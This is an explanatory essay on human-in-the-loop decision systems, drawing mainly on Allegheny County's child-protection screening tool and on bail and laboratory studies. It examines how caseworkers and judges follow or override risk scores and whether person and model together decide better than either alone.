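# Human-in-the-loop decision systems: how people use machine recommendations, what their feedback teaches the model, and who is left out

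## The parts of a human-in-the-loop decision system

In a human-in-the-loop decision system, a model produces a score or a recommendation and a person makes the decision. Public agencies, hospitals and lenders use such systems for choices they are unwilling to leave to software, such as whether to investigate a family, how to treat a patient or whether to grant a loan. The user is the person who sees the model's output and decides. An affected person is someone whose life the decision changes and who usually never sees the system. Researchers call it an override when the user departs from the recommendation.

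### One call, from report to record

Suppose a teacher in Pittsburgh rings the child protection hotline because a pupil keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. Pittsburgh is in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, the first automated risk model in child protection, since August 2016. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes what happens to such a call. It is partly an insiders' account, because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract with the county.

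State staff sort the report first. Allegations of abuse, as state law defines it, always lead to an investigation, and the score plays no part in that decision. The teacher's report alleges neglect, as the large majority do, so the county may choose whether to investigate. A call screener writes down the allegation, lists the people in the household and runs the tool, which draws on county records about all of them: earlier child protection reports, jail and juvenile probation records, use of behavioural health services, and birth records. Screeners could look up much of the same information by hand, and before 2016 the county expected them to, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found and could not check whether they had looked.

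The tool then gives each child a whole-number score from 1 to 20, and the screener sees only the highest score in the household. The scores rank children by predicted risk, with 5 percent of the children scored at each number, so a 20 places a child in the top 5 percent (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The predicted risk is that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years if the county investigates. The tool's first version also contained a second model, which predicted whether someone would report the child again after the county had declined to investigate. The developers dropped that model in 2018, partly because a custody dispute or repeated calls about one problem could produce a high score without any serious maltreatment.

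A threshold is the score at which the rules change. In Allegheny it is 18. Under the first version, a removal score of 18 or more labeled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener who wanted to close the call needed a supervisor's approval, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020). Screening in a call means sending an investigator. The county chose the cut-off to catch as many as possible of the children at heightened risk of fatal or near-fatal injury. The word "mandatory" was always too strong, which is why Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) put it in quotation marks.

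Later versions turned the label into a default. Under the rules described in Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), if a score is 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the software displays "high-risk protocol" instead of the number and preselects an investigation. A supervisor can reject it but must justify the decision in writing. If the score is 12 or less and every child in the household is at least seven, the software preselects the option not to investigate, but staff can order an investigation without special approval. Rejecting a preselected investigation therefore takes more effort than ordering one the tool didn't recommend. Scores of 18 to 20 cover the top 15 percent of children, but the high-risk rule applied to 24 percent of calls in 2019, presumably because one high-scoring child is enough to flag a whole household.

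Calls between the two protocols have no default. The screener recommends whether to investigate and the supervisor decides, so the "user" in Allegheny is two people. If they decide to investigate, a different worker from a regional office visits the home, speaks to teachers and relatives, and must finish within 60 days. That worker never sees the score. The county may then open a case, and in severe cases a court may remove the child. If the supervisor closes the call, nobody visits, and the county learns nothing more about the child unless someone reports the family again.

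### Training and labels

An investigated call can later become training data. Training means fitting a model's weights to past cases with known outcomes, and the recorded outcome of each case is its label. For the second version of the tool, Vaithianathan and colleagues started with 82,211 records of children named in calls between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 45,801 that the county had investigated, because the model predicts what happens after an investigation and the other records had no such outcome. This gap in the data also distorts later models. The label was whether a court had ordered the child's removal within two years. They trained the model on 32,224 records and held back 13,577 to test it. Their chosen method kept 126 of 451 candidate variables. Given one child whom a court later removed and one whom no court removed, the model ranked the removed child higher about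 76 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Removal is a stand-in for harm, which no agency can record directly. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' web page on the tool, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, doesn't make this distinction and describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". But harm can go unnoticed by the courts, which can also remove children by mistake. The developers knew this, so they compared scores with hospital records and found that children in high-risk calls had 1.73 times the odds of a later hospital or emergency visit for injury. As a check, they ran the same comparison for cancer, which neglect does not cause, and found no clear link across all children. Among non-Black children, however, the odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer, close to the 1.89 for injury, so the check is much less reassuring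 for that group than the developers' conclusion suggests.

### What developers, users and affected people can see

The developers can see the model's weights, the historical records with names removed, and the outcomes of thousands of cases at once, but they do not hear the teacher's call.

Screeners and supervisors have the call, the family's records and the score, but they don't know how the tool turns the records into the score. In a survey a few months after launch, 89 percent of screeners said they understood the content of the data sources. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported that researchers who later interviewed screeners found that staff did not know which data the tool used or how it weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly altered entries to see what changed the score. The hotline also did not routinely tell screeners how their decisions had turned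 out, except in rare cases of death or near-death. In 2024 the county still listed giving screeners feedback on their overrides as future work.

The family sees only whether an investigator comes to the door. Parents and their lawyers are not allowed to know the score, according to the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), and can never be sure what part it played. The courts have no access to it either. Keeping the score from investigators is sensible because it prevents the number from influencing the inquiry meant to test the allegation. But keeping it from the family means that the people who know the household best cannot notice if the tool has, say, matched them to someone else's records.

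### Two loops under one name

The county told the Associated Press that its workers are always "in the loop". The phrase has at least two meanings, which offer very different assurances. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to three fields. In aviation, the human in the loop is an operator who must prevent harm, and in the debate over autonomous weapons, it is someone who must authorise an action. In machine learning, it is a person whose input helps train the model. The aviation and weapons meanings describe what can be called the decision loop, in which a person approves or rejects an action before it happens, while the machine learning meaning describes the learning loop, in which human input changes the model.

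A person in the decision loop may still provide little oversight. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), Baum and Laux define a human in the loop as someone whose contribution the process needs to produce any output. A human *on* the loop can stop or change a process that would otherwise run without them, and Baum and Laux count only this corrective role as oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) restates their point by describing a person who must approve every output as a gate, which supplies no oversight if staff pass it as a matter of routine. Allegheny mixes the two arrangements. For a middling score nothing happens until staff choose, but for a score of 18 or more the software has already selected the investigation and the supervisor's distinctive power is to object. De-Arteaga and colleagues provide some evidence on whether staff use that power well. They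 found that screeners departed from many scores that a technical fault had made wrong.

The learning loop provides no oversight, mainly because training only changes how a model scores later cases. It cannot stop an investigator who is already on the way to the wrong house. People who give feedback also have no say in how it is used. Developers choose the training data, and one correction among tens of thousands of records may barely change the model's weights. Allegheny's screeners, for instance, can report a score that looks wrong but cannot change it. The training data for the second version of the tool ended on July 31, 2016, just before the tool went live, so no screener's override could have affected its weights through the data. Staff opinion did influence the developers, who dropped the re-report model partly because screeners did not think the cases it scored highly were worth investigating.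 But a family with a wrong score in 2017 was protected only if a supervisor was willing to reject that score.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue against using the word "loop" for decisions. The image comes from remote-controlled machines, in which sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the motors. An engineer can extend this circuit to run through a human operator. They argue that decision systems have no such return path, because information arrives from many places and a decision goes out, but nothing routinely flows back to the sources. The word can also mislead because keeping a colleague "in the loop" usually means only keeping them informed, so a listener may assume that a person has control when they only receive information. They call exploiting this confusion "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and define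 it as mentioning a human to make a system look good while leaving out what that human does. They also see a legal temptation to do this, since some rights in European data protection law apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means. They accept only interactive machine learning, where people correct a model as it learns, as a real loop, and they add that nobody designed it to provide oversight.

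Their claim that there is no return path is a little too strong for Allegheny. An investigator's findings go into the county's records, where they can raise or lower the family's score at the next call and may eventually become a label. But the findings don't go back to the screener who made the decision. Instead of relying on the loop metaphor, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can step in and whether stepping in changes anything.

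### An invented hotline

Real hotlines never learn the true answer for every call, which makes it hard to count mistakes, so consider an invented hotline that receives 1,000 calls, each about a different child. If nobody visits, 100 of these children will come to harm. A model ranks all the calls, and the agency has enough staff for 300 visits, so its threshold is set at the 300th call in the ranking. The model's top 300 calls include 70 of the 100 children. Experienced workers, choosing 300 calls without the model, find 60.

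A false positive means the agency visits a family where no harm was coming, and a false negative means it fails to visit a child it should have.

| Who chooses the 300 visits (invented figures) | Children found | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 70 | 230 | 30 |
| Workers alone | 60 | 240 | 40 |

Choosing 300 calls at random would find about 30 of the children who would be harmed, so both the model and the workers do better than chance. More than three-quarters of the model's visits still go to families where no child would have been harmed, because harm is rare among the calls. A false negative leaves a child in danger, while a false positive puts a family through the fear and stigma of an investigation. If the agency hired staff for another 100 visits, it would probably miss fewer children and would almost certainly investigate more families unnecessarily.

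In Allegheny, researchers have to use a recorded event as a proxy for harm, and their choice of event can greatly change the error rate they measure. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a false negative when the county closes a call and a child on it enters foster care within six months. They try two definitions of a false positive on the same calls and decisions. For calls about Black children after the tool's introduction, the false positive rate was 41 percent when they counted investigations with no removal in the next six months, and 20 percent when they counted investigations that confirmed no allegation.

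The invented table does not show how many children both the model and the workers found. At least 30 must appear on both lists, since 70 and 60 add up to 130 and there are only 100 children. The workers' 60 could all be among the model's 70, or they could include all 30 children the model missed. A worker who sees the model's ranking before choosing might therefore find fewer than 70 children or considerably more, depending on which recommendations the worker overrides.

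## How decision-makers follow or override a recommendation

Suppose the workers at the invented hotline see the model's ranking before they choose their 300 visits. They cancel 50 of the visits it recommends and visit 50 other families instead. The cancelled visits would have reached 5 of the children who will come to harm without a visit, and the new visits reach 10. The workers have overridden the model on 100 of the 1,000 calls and reached 75 of these children, whereas following every recommendation would have reached 70.

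Each call falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the model was right and whether the workers followed its recommendation. The model is right if it recommends a visit for a child who would otherwise come to harm, or no visit for a child who would not.

| 1,000 calls (invented figures) | Workers followed the model | Workers overrode the model |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 695 | 45 |
| Model wrong | 205 | 55 |

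Over-reliance means following the model when it is wrong, as the workers did on 205 calls. Under-reliance means overriding it when it is right, as they did on 45. An agency can easily count its overrides, but it can tell little about their quality from the count alone. If the cancelled visits had included 10 of the children and the new visits only 5, the workers would still have overridden 10 percent of the recommendations, but they would have found 65 children instead of 75.

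The 205 cases of over-reliance look worse than they are. Only 100 children will come to harm, so at least 200 of any 300 visits must go to families where no child will be harmed. On many of those calls, nothing the worker could see or hear would have shown that the model was wrong.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and anchoring

Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It means following a machine's output, or its failure to flag a problem, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide it into two errors. In an omission error, the user misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when a call screener closes a low-scoring call even though the caller has described a toddler left alone overnight. In a commission error, the user acts on a wrong recommendation, as when a screener sends an investigator because of a high score that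 plainly rests on another family's records.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a model's advice even where it is more accurate than one's own judgement. It typically occurs after people see the model make a mistake. In the experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied less on a model after watching it repeat a mistake. Letting them make small adjustments to its output reduced the aversion, and some knowingly gave up accuracy to gain that control.

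Time pressure and complex tasks make automation bias more likely, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it. The kind of task may matter too. Researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnosis, such as in cockpits, hospitals and industrial control rooms, where a user could in principle check the answer. They have mostly found algorithm aversion in forecasts of sales, students' grades or defendants' behaviour. One plausible reason is that even a good forecast of human behaviour is often wrong, so its users see many errors. But the pattern may also reflect which tasks researchers chose to study. Child protection screening is a forecast that staff make under time pressure, so we cannot tell from these findings whether its users will be more prone to automation bias or algorithm aversion.

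People can also give a model too little weight without having seen it fail. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which professional radiologists underweighted the AI's predictions and treated them as independent of their own information. That is a mistake when both come partly from the same X-ray, because agreement between two readings of one image is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate tests.

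Anchoring is the pull of a displayed number on the judgement that follows it. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, measured this pull among 554 people they recruited online. Each participant read profiles of 25 real criminal defendants and estimated how likely each was to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. A random half or so also saw a model's risk score. For each defendant, Green and Chen calculated the score's influence as

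I = (t − c) / (r − c)

where c is the average estimate from people who did not see the score, t is the average from people who did, and r is the score itself. A value of 0 means that people ignored the score and 1 means that they adopted it. The average was 0.61. If people without the score put a defendant's risk at 30 percent and the score was 50 percent, people who saw it would typically say about 42 percent.

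Of the 156 participants who explained how they used the score, about half said they took it as a baseline and adjusted it, and another 37 percent said they formed their own view first. A person who adjusts from a baseline may override the score but still end up closer to it than the evidence warrants, which a count of overrides would not show. This is one reason some designers hide the score until the user has recorded a first judgement.

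Anchoring does no harm if people adjust further from the score when it is less accurate, but these participants could not tell when it was less accurate. Their ratings of the model's accuracy were unrelated to how well it had done on the 25 defendants they saw. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* reports a later experiment by Green and Chen in which people again did not adjust their reliance to the model's performance.

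### The Allegheny glitch

Researchers could not ethically show real call screeners false scores to test their response, but a software fault in Allegheny County did so by accident. When a screener ran the tool, some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the model could score a family with a long child protection history as if it had none. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were equal or close to the recalculated ones. Some differences had a more ordinary cause, such as the county naming a different adult as the alleged perpetrator after the call.

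The analysis covers decisions up to December 2017. It leaves out calls without a score, calls that the law required the county to investigate, and calls about families already under investigation. Staff had a choice on the remaining 11,802 calls.

Staff clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of calls both before and after its launch, probably because the county investigates as many as its resources allow. But they chose different calls after the launch. Among calls with a recalculated score high enough for the "mandatory" flag, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

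Staff sometimes overrode the software, however. They investigated 66 percent of the calls it flagged and 57 percent of those it flagged by mistake, although closing a flagged call required a supervisor's approval. The difference was much larger for scores that were too low. Among calls shown with a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. These extra investigations seem to have been justified. More than half of the investigations of underestimated calls led the county to provide services to the family, compared with 15 percent of the other investigations in that range.

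This is good evidence that low scores did not lead staff to make omission errors, but it does not show that anyone noticed the fault. The underestimated families had higher recalculated scores, so their files usually contained more worrying information. A screener who read the files and never looked at the score would also have investigated these families more often.

There is much less evidence on mistaken flags. In a 2022 re-analysis, De-Arteaga and colleagues adjusted for the type of allegation, the month and the individual screener, using a slightly different set of calls that included only 41 wrongly flagged ones. With 41 calls, a rate of 57 percent has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. If the original analysis had a similar number, the gap between 57 and 66 percent could easily be due to chance. In the re-analysis, staff investigated wrongly flagged calls more often than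 comparable calls without a flag, and those investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. These differences may be signs of commission errors, but the sample was too small to confirm either one.

The recalculated score is what the model would have predicted from the right inputs, and that prediction could still be wrong about the child. The county's decision to provide services is a better check, but it exists only for the families that staff chose to investigate. The glitch also didn't affect families at random, since a query that wrongly returns zero doesn't change the score of a family with no history.

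Allegheny's screeners also had two advantages that users elsewhere may lack. They could still look up the correct history in the county's records, and many had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool will behave the same way. Their study does not provide enough evidence to tell, and the share of screeners who have never worked without a score grows with every new hire.

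### What caseworkers say about a score

Decision records show what staff did with a score but not why. Douglas County in Colorado let researchers record its screening meetings soon after it introduced a similar tool, which also scores children from 1 to 20. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 meetings about 207 reports. As part of a randomised trial, the county let only some teams see the score, and it told those teams to discuss each report before opening the score.

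When the score matched the team's view, the team said so and moved on, and nobody in the transcripts questioned the score. Teams gave little attention to scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed how often children with each score were later removed from home, which could have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

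Teams talked most about scores that contradicted their judgment, usually to explain why the tool was wrong. They said it gave too much weight to a family's past or to parents' drinking, or that it could not account for a parent already seeing a counsellor. One team justified closing a report that had scored 19 by saying the family's problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Only two scores, a 16 and a 20, changed a team's decision, both times from closing the report to having someone look into it. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant link between scores and decisions.

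This looks like under-reliance, but the transcripts cannot show whether the teams or the scores were right. Some of the teams' objections were sound, because the tool used only historical data and did not take the new allegation into account. Others rested on a misunderstanding, as when staff expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score although the tool did not use criminal records. Eiermann and colleagues did not find principled resistance to the tool, so "aversion" may be the wrong word for teams that mostly trusted their own reading of a report more. Because the teams questioned only the scores they disagreed with, they would not look for a mistake that they and the tool had both made.

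The recordings come from one county in the tool's early days, and the caseworkers knew that researchers would watch them. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) follows a similar tool in a larger county in the western United States for almost two years after its launch. Because of a software limit, the county's screening teams could open the score in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones. The study uses this difference to analyze about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023, each covering one child in one report. It concludes that teams with access to the score accepted fewer low-risk reports for follow-up, and sent more of those they did accept to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. It found no such effect on high-risk reports. The effects were small and faded over time, even though teams opened the score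 more often.

The study's design is weaker than its abstract suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences analysis, which would compare how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the launch, but the limitations section says that unreliable timestamps made this impossible. The study instead depends mainly on comparing mornings with afternoons after the launch, and the two differed in other ways. Morning teams accepted 48 percent of reports and afternoon teams 37 percent, although the average risk score was the same. The mix of reports and families also differed. The small effects could therefore come partly from the time of day.

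### When the score comes with advice

The western county's software displayed each score in a colour. Haim and Vaithianathan found that teams accepted more reports when the score crossed from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), but most other colour changes had no clear effect. The county had not told staff what to do at each colour, and they may have read red as an instruction to investigate.

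Kentucky offers a clearer test of whether a recommendation affects decisions separately from the prediction behind it. The state has scored the risk of people awaiting trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges' decisions about bail*. In June 2011, it began recommending that judges not set money bail, which a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial, if the defendant's predicted risk was low or moderate. The formula for the prediction did not change. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) compares decisions before and after that date for defendants just below and just above the cut-off for high risk.

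The new policy also required judges to consider the prediction, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated that judges had already used it in about 80 percent of cases and adjusted for the rest. After this adjustment, the recommendation increased decisions without money bail by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Such decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges hardly needed a model to recognise those defendants as low risk, so they can't have learned much from the prediction.

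Albright argues that when a judge follows a recommendation to release someone who then commits a crime, part of the blame falls on whoever designed the recommendation. If so, judges follow advice partly to protect themselves, a motive that none of the three psychological tendencies captures. This also suggests that an agency can change what its staff do by changing who takes the blame, without improving the model.

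Even so, Kentucky's judges rejected much of the advice. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose by four percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the advice, according to the American Constitution Society (2018). Albright's result is consistent with this because it concerns the type of bail a judge sets, not whether the defendant leaves jail. Green and Chen note that judges in Kentucky and Virginia also relied on their tools less over time, much like the teams in the western county.

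### Unequal overrides

Users can treat two people differently even when a model gives them the same score. In a slide presentation of the Kentucky research, Albright reports that judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same predicted risk. An earlier version of that work, which De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise, also found that judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, so white defendants were more likely to benefit from them. The evidence on the overall effect is mixed, however, since another study of the Kentucky reform, cited by Green and Chen, found no effect on racial disparities.

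In their own experiment, Green and Chen found that people responded to the model's score differently for Black and white defendants, a pattern they call "disparate interactions". The score influenced people equally for both groups when it was lower than the estimate they made without it. When it was higher, its influence was 25.9 percent stronger for Black defendants (0.68, compared with 0.54 for white defendants). Participants also gave estimates above the score for 30 percent of Black defendants and 22 percent of white defendants.

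The percentages overstate the effect. When the score raised participants' estimates, the average increase was 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that participants departed from the score unequally by race, partly because they double-counted criminal history. The model had already taken prior arrests and convictions into account, but participants raised their estimates further for people who had many of them, and Black defendants in this sample had more on average. Once Green and Chen controlled for such differences, the defendant's race no longer predicted whether participants departed from the score, so users can produce a racial gap without responding to race directly.

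The participants were members of the public doing a short online task, so the results may not carry over to judges. But the findings do seem to hold across tasks and designs. In *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2020) report the same kind of bias in predictions about both loan applicants and defendants, and under all six tested ways of presenting the model's advice.

In the 2022 re-analysis, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that Allegheny's screeners followed the score differently for Black children. With the tool, staff investigated 62 percent of calls involving Black children and 53 percent of other calls, a gap of 9 percentage points, the same as before the tool arrived. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent, a gap of 15 points. Staff kept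 the gap smaller than the score alone would have made it, apparently because they considered things the score left out.

How readily users correct an error may also depend on whom it hurts. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review student work already graded 5 out of 10. Some teachers saw work that deserved an 8 and others saw work that deserved a 2, with each of the student's five answers marked as correct or incorrect. The researchers randomly told each teacher that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI system.

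Teachers corrected an overly harsh grade less when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. On average, their new grade was 1.59 points away from the fair one in the AI case and 1.39 points away in the colleague case. These plain averages differ by 0.20 points, but Goulas and colleagues' regression puts the difference at 0.30, which is the basis for their headline figure of 22 percent. When the grade was too generous, the label made no significant difference. Both groups left a good part of the original three-point error in place, which fits anchoring, but every teacher saw a grade, so the experiment did not measure how they would have marked the work without one.

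Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as able and responsible. But they also found that teachers on average rated the source of the grade less favourably when they believed it was an AI, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The evidence for the unequal correction is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

A harsh grade resembles a risk score that is too high, and the Allegheny re-analysis hints at the same weakness. Staff there were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Judges in Maryland did the reverse, according to a study that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe. For violent offences, they tended to follow sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly low and discount those that were mistakenly high. People rather than software had made those mistakes, which would fit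 the Greek result that reviewers corrected a harsh error more fully when they believed a person had made it. But judges and teachers differ in too many other ways for the comparison to prove much.

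## Measuring whether person and model together decide better

Researchers call it augmentation when a person and a model together do better than the person alone, and synergy when they do better than either alone. At the invented hotline, the workers alone find 60 of the 100 children who will come to harm, and the model alone finds 70. Suppose the workers find 65 when they use the model. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the model helped the workers, but the agency would have found five more children by following the model's ranking without them.

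Where the law requires a person to decide, the relevant test is augmentation (whether the person decides better with the model than without it), because the only alternative is that person without help. But anyone who claims that human review improves on the model is claiming synergy, meaning that the pair does better than either the person or the model alone. Testing that claim requires results on comparable cases for the person alone, the model alone and the two together. Agencies seldom have results for the model alone, because they would have to let software decide real cases to get them.

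### When overrides help

Start from the model's 300 recommended visits. A worker drops 60 of the flagged calls and adds 60 unflagged ones, so the number of visits stays the same. If 6 of the dropped calls and 12 of the added ones concern children who will come to harm, the total rises from 70 to 70 − 6 + 12 = 76. In general, if the worker swaps k calls, and real cases make up a share d of the dropped calls and a share a of the added ones, then

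change in children found = k × (a − d)

Overrides therefore help only when real cases are more common among the added calls than among the dropped ones. Here 20 percent of the added calls (a) and 10 percent of the dropped calls (d) are real cases, which gives 60 × (0.20 − 0.10) = 6 more children.

The condition is hard to meet because the model has already flagged most of the real cases. Real cases make up 23 percent of the 300 flagged calls (70) and only 4 percent of the other 700 (30). A worker who swapped 60 flagged calls for 60 unflagged ones at random would on average lose 14 real cases and gain 2 or 3.

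| 60 calls swapped (invented figures) | Real cases dropped | Real cases added | Children found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed worker | 6 | 12 | 76 |
| Poorly informed worker | 12 | 6 | 64 |
| Random swaps, on average | 14 | 2.6 | 59 |

Only the well-informed worker achieves synergy. The poorly informed worker still finds more than the 60 that workers find without the model, so an agency that measured only augmentation would count that worker's overrides as a success, even though on average they made the result worse.

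The better the model, the more a worker must know to improve on its choices, because fewer of the unflagged calls are real cases. If the model were no better than chance, real cases would make up 10 percent of both groups. Random swaps would then do no harm on average, and any knowledge the worker had would improve the results.

The formula counts children at risk but doesn't measure how much a visit would help them. A worker might replace a high-risk family that an investigator saw last month with a lower-risk family that a visit would help more. The formula would score that override as a mistake, even though it may be a good decision.

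### What the laboratory experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence on synergy. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which reported how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. It put the different measures on one scale using Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

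On average, the combinations of person and model did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 percent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), a result called augmentation. Synergy would require them to beat the better of the two working alone, and on average they did worse (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average combines gains and losses. When people alone did better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46, interval 0.28 to 0.66), but when the AI did better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54, interval −0.71 to −0.37). One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was right 73 percent of the time. People sorting photographs of birds scored 81 percent alone and 90 percent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 percent alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they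 would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. A stronger model also leaves less for a person to correct by overriding it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no detectable difference to joint performance, but the kind of task did. Combinations performed worse when choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27) and seemed to perform better when creating content, such as text or images (g = 0.19), though that gain could be due to chance. Decisions about investigations, bail and treatment are choices between fixed options.

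The figure of −0.23 is a poor forecast for any particular system, because the results varied enormously and chance accounts for little of the variation. The standard is also demanding, because researchers pick the better of person and AI after seeing how both performed, whereas an agency has to choose beforehand. When their performance is close, luck also makes whichever comes out ahead look better than it is.

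Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, raise a more basic objection. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that participants mostly had no chance to learn. In the typical study, participants completed one session with no practice and a median of 30 cases. They never learned the right answers, so they had little basis for deciding when to override the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies included conditions with outcome feedback, in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

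Synergy was tentatively higher where participants did get outcome feedback.

| Results compared | Synergy (Hedges' g) | 95 percent credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With outcome feedback | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations, no outcome feedback | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and outcome feedback | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

Berger and colleagues estimate the overall difference between studies with and without feedback at 0.34, with a credible interval from −0.01 to 0.69. A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and the statistical model. Among studies that also gave explanations, the difference was 0.60 (0 to 0.94). Among studies without explanations, they found no sign that feedback mattered. This may be because people need feedback to learn which explanations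 to believe.

They warn that this evidence is correlational. None of the 74 studies randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed in other ways. The most favourable row in the table also depends on only 24 results. Still, the direction of the pattern stayed the same when they adjusted for each of the other study features that Vaccaro and colleagues had examined. The pattern makes the original average weaker evidence about workers who learn on the job.

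How much workers can learn on the job depends on the feedback they get. Feedback helps when it is accurate and prompt, but Allegheny's screeners rarely get any.

### Two trials in child protection

Unlike laboratory tasks, a county's decisions about children have no known right answer, so researchers have to look for signs that the children came to less harm. They have done this in two randomised trials.

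*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a trial in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. The trial included 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports between November 2020 and March 2022. Software randomly decided whether teams could see a household's score, and the household kept that assignment if someone reported it again. The tool resembled Allegheny's, but it gave no recommendation, and teams were free to ignore it. According to their notes, teams looked at the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could. The study is part of a research programme led by Vaithianathan, who developed the tool, and Putnam-Hornstein.

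To measure harm without relying on the agency's own decisions, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records. Children whose scores were available had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury (about 0.13 per child, compared with 0.17). The p-value was 0.068, meaning a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time if the tool had no effect. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). All six kinds of visit were less frequent, but none of the individual differences was significant at the 5 percent level.

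Grimon and Mills chose the six outcomes in advance but not the method for combining them, and a simpler count of visits gave a p-value of 0.100. A real benefit seems likely, but its size is quite uncertain. The number of repeat reports and removals did not clearly change.

The teams achieved this by choosing different children at a given score, not by following the score. They investigated about 30 percent of reports with or without it, and seeing it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. Investigators found injuries on 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it did not. Children whose reports the team closed also later had somewhat fewer harm-related hospital visits when the team had the score.

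The score improved teams' decisions even though they didn't follow it. Grimon and Mills think it saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for the new allegation. With the score available, teams wrote more in their notes about who else was in the household and what was new in the family's situation. The gains were concentrated in reports where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion ran long. Both findings fit this explanation, but Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded teams to think about family history.

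No group in the trial had decisions made by the score alone, because the law requires some investigations and forbids others whatever the score. To separate the effect of the score from that of the teams, Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Where the teams' decisions matched this rule, they used the observed outcomes. For children whom teams investigated but who fell outside the top 30 percent, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the score. For children in the top 30 percent whom teams did not investigate, they tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

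Under realistic assumptions, the teams with the score did better than this generous estimate of the score alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. This result is weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that the combination would outperform automation. The trial is good evidence of augmentation but only suggestive evidence of synergy.

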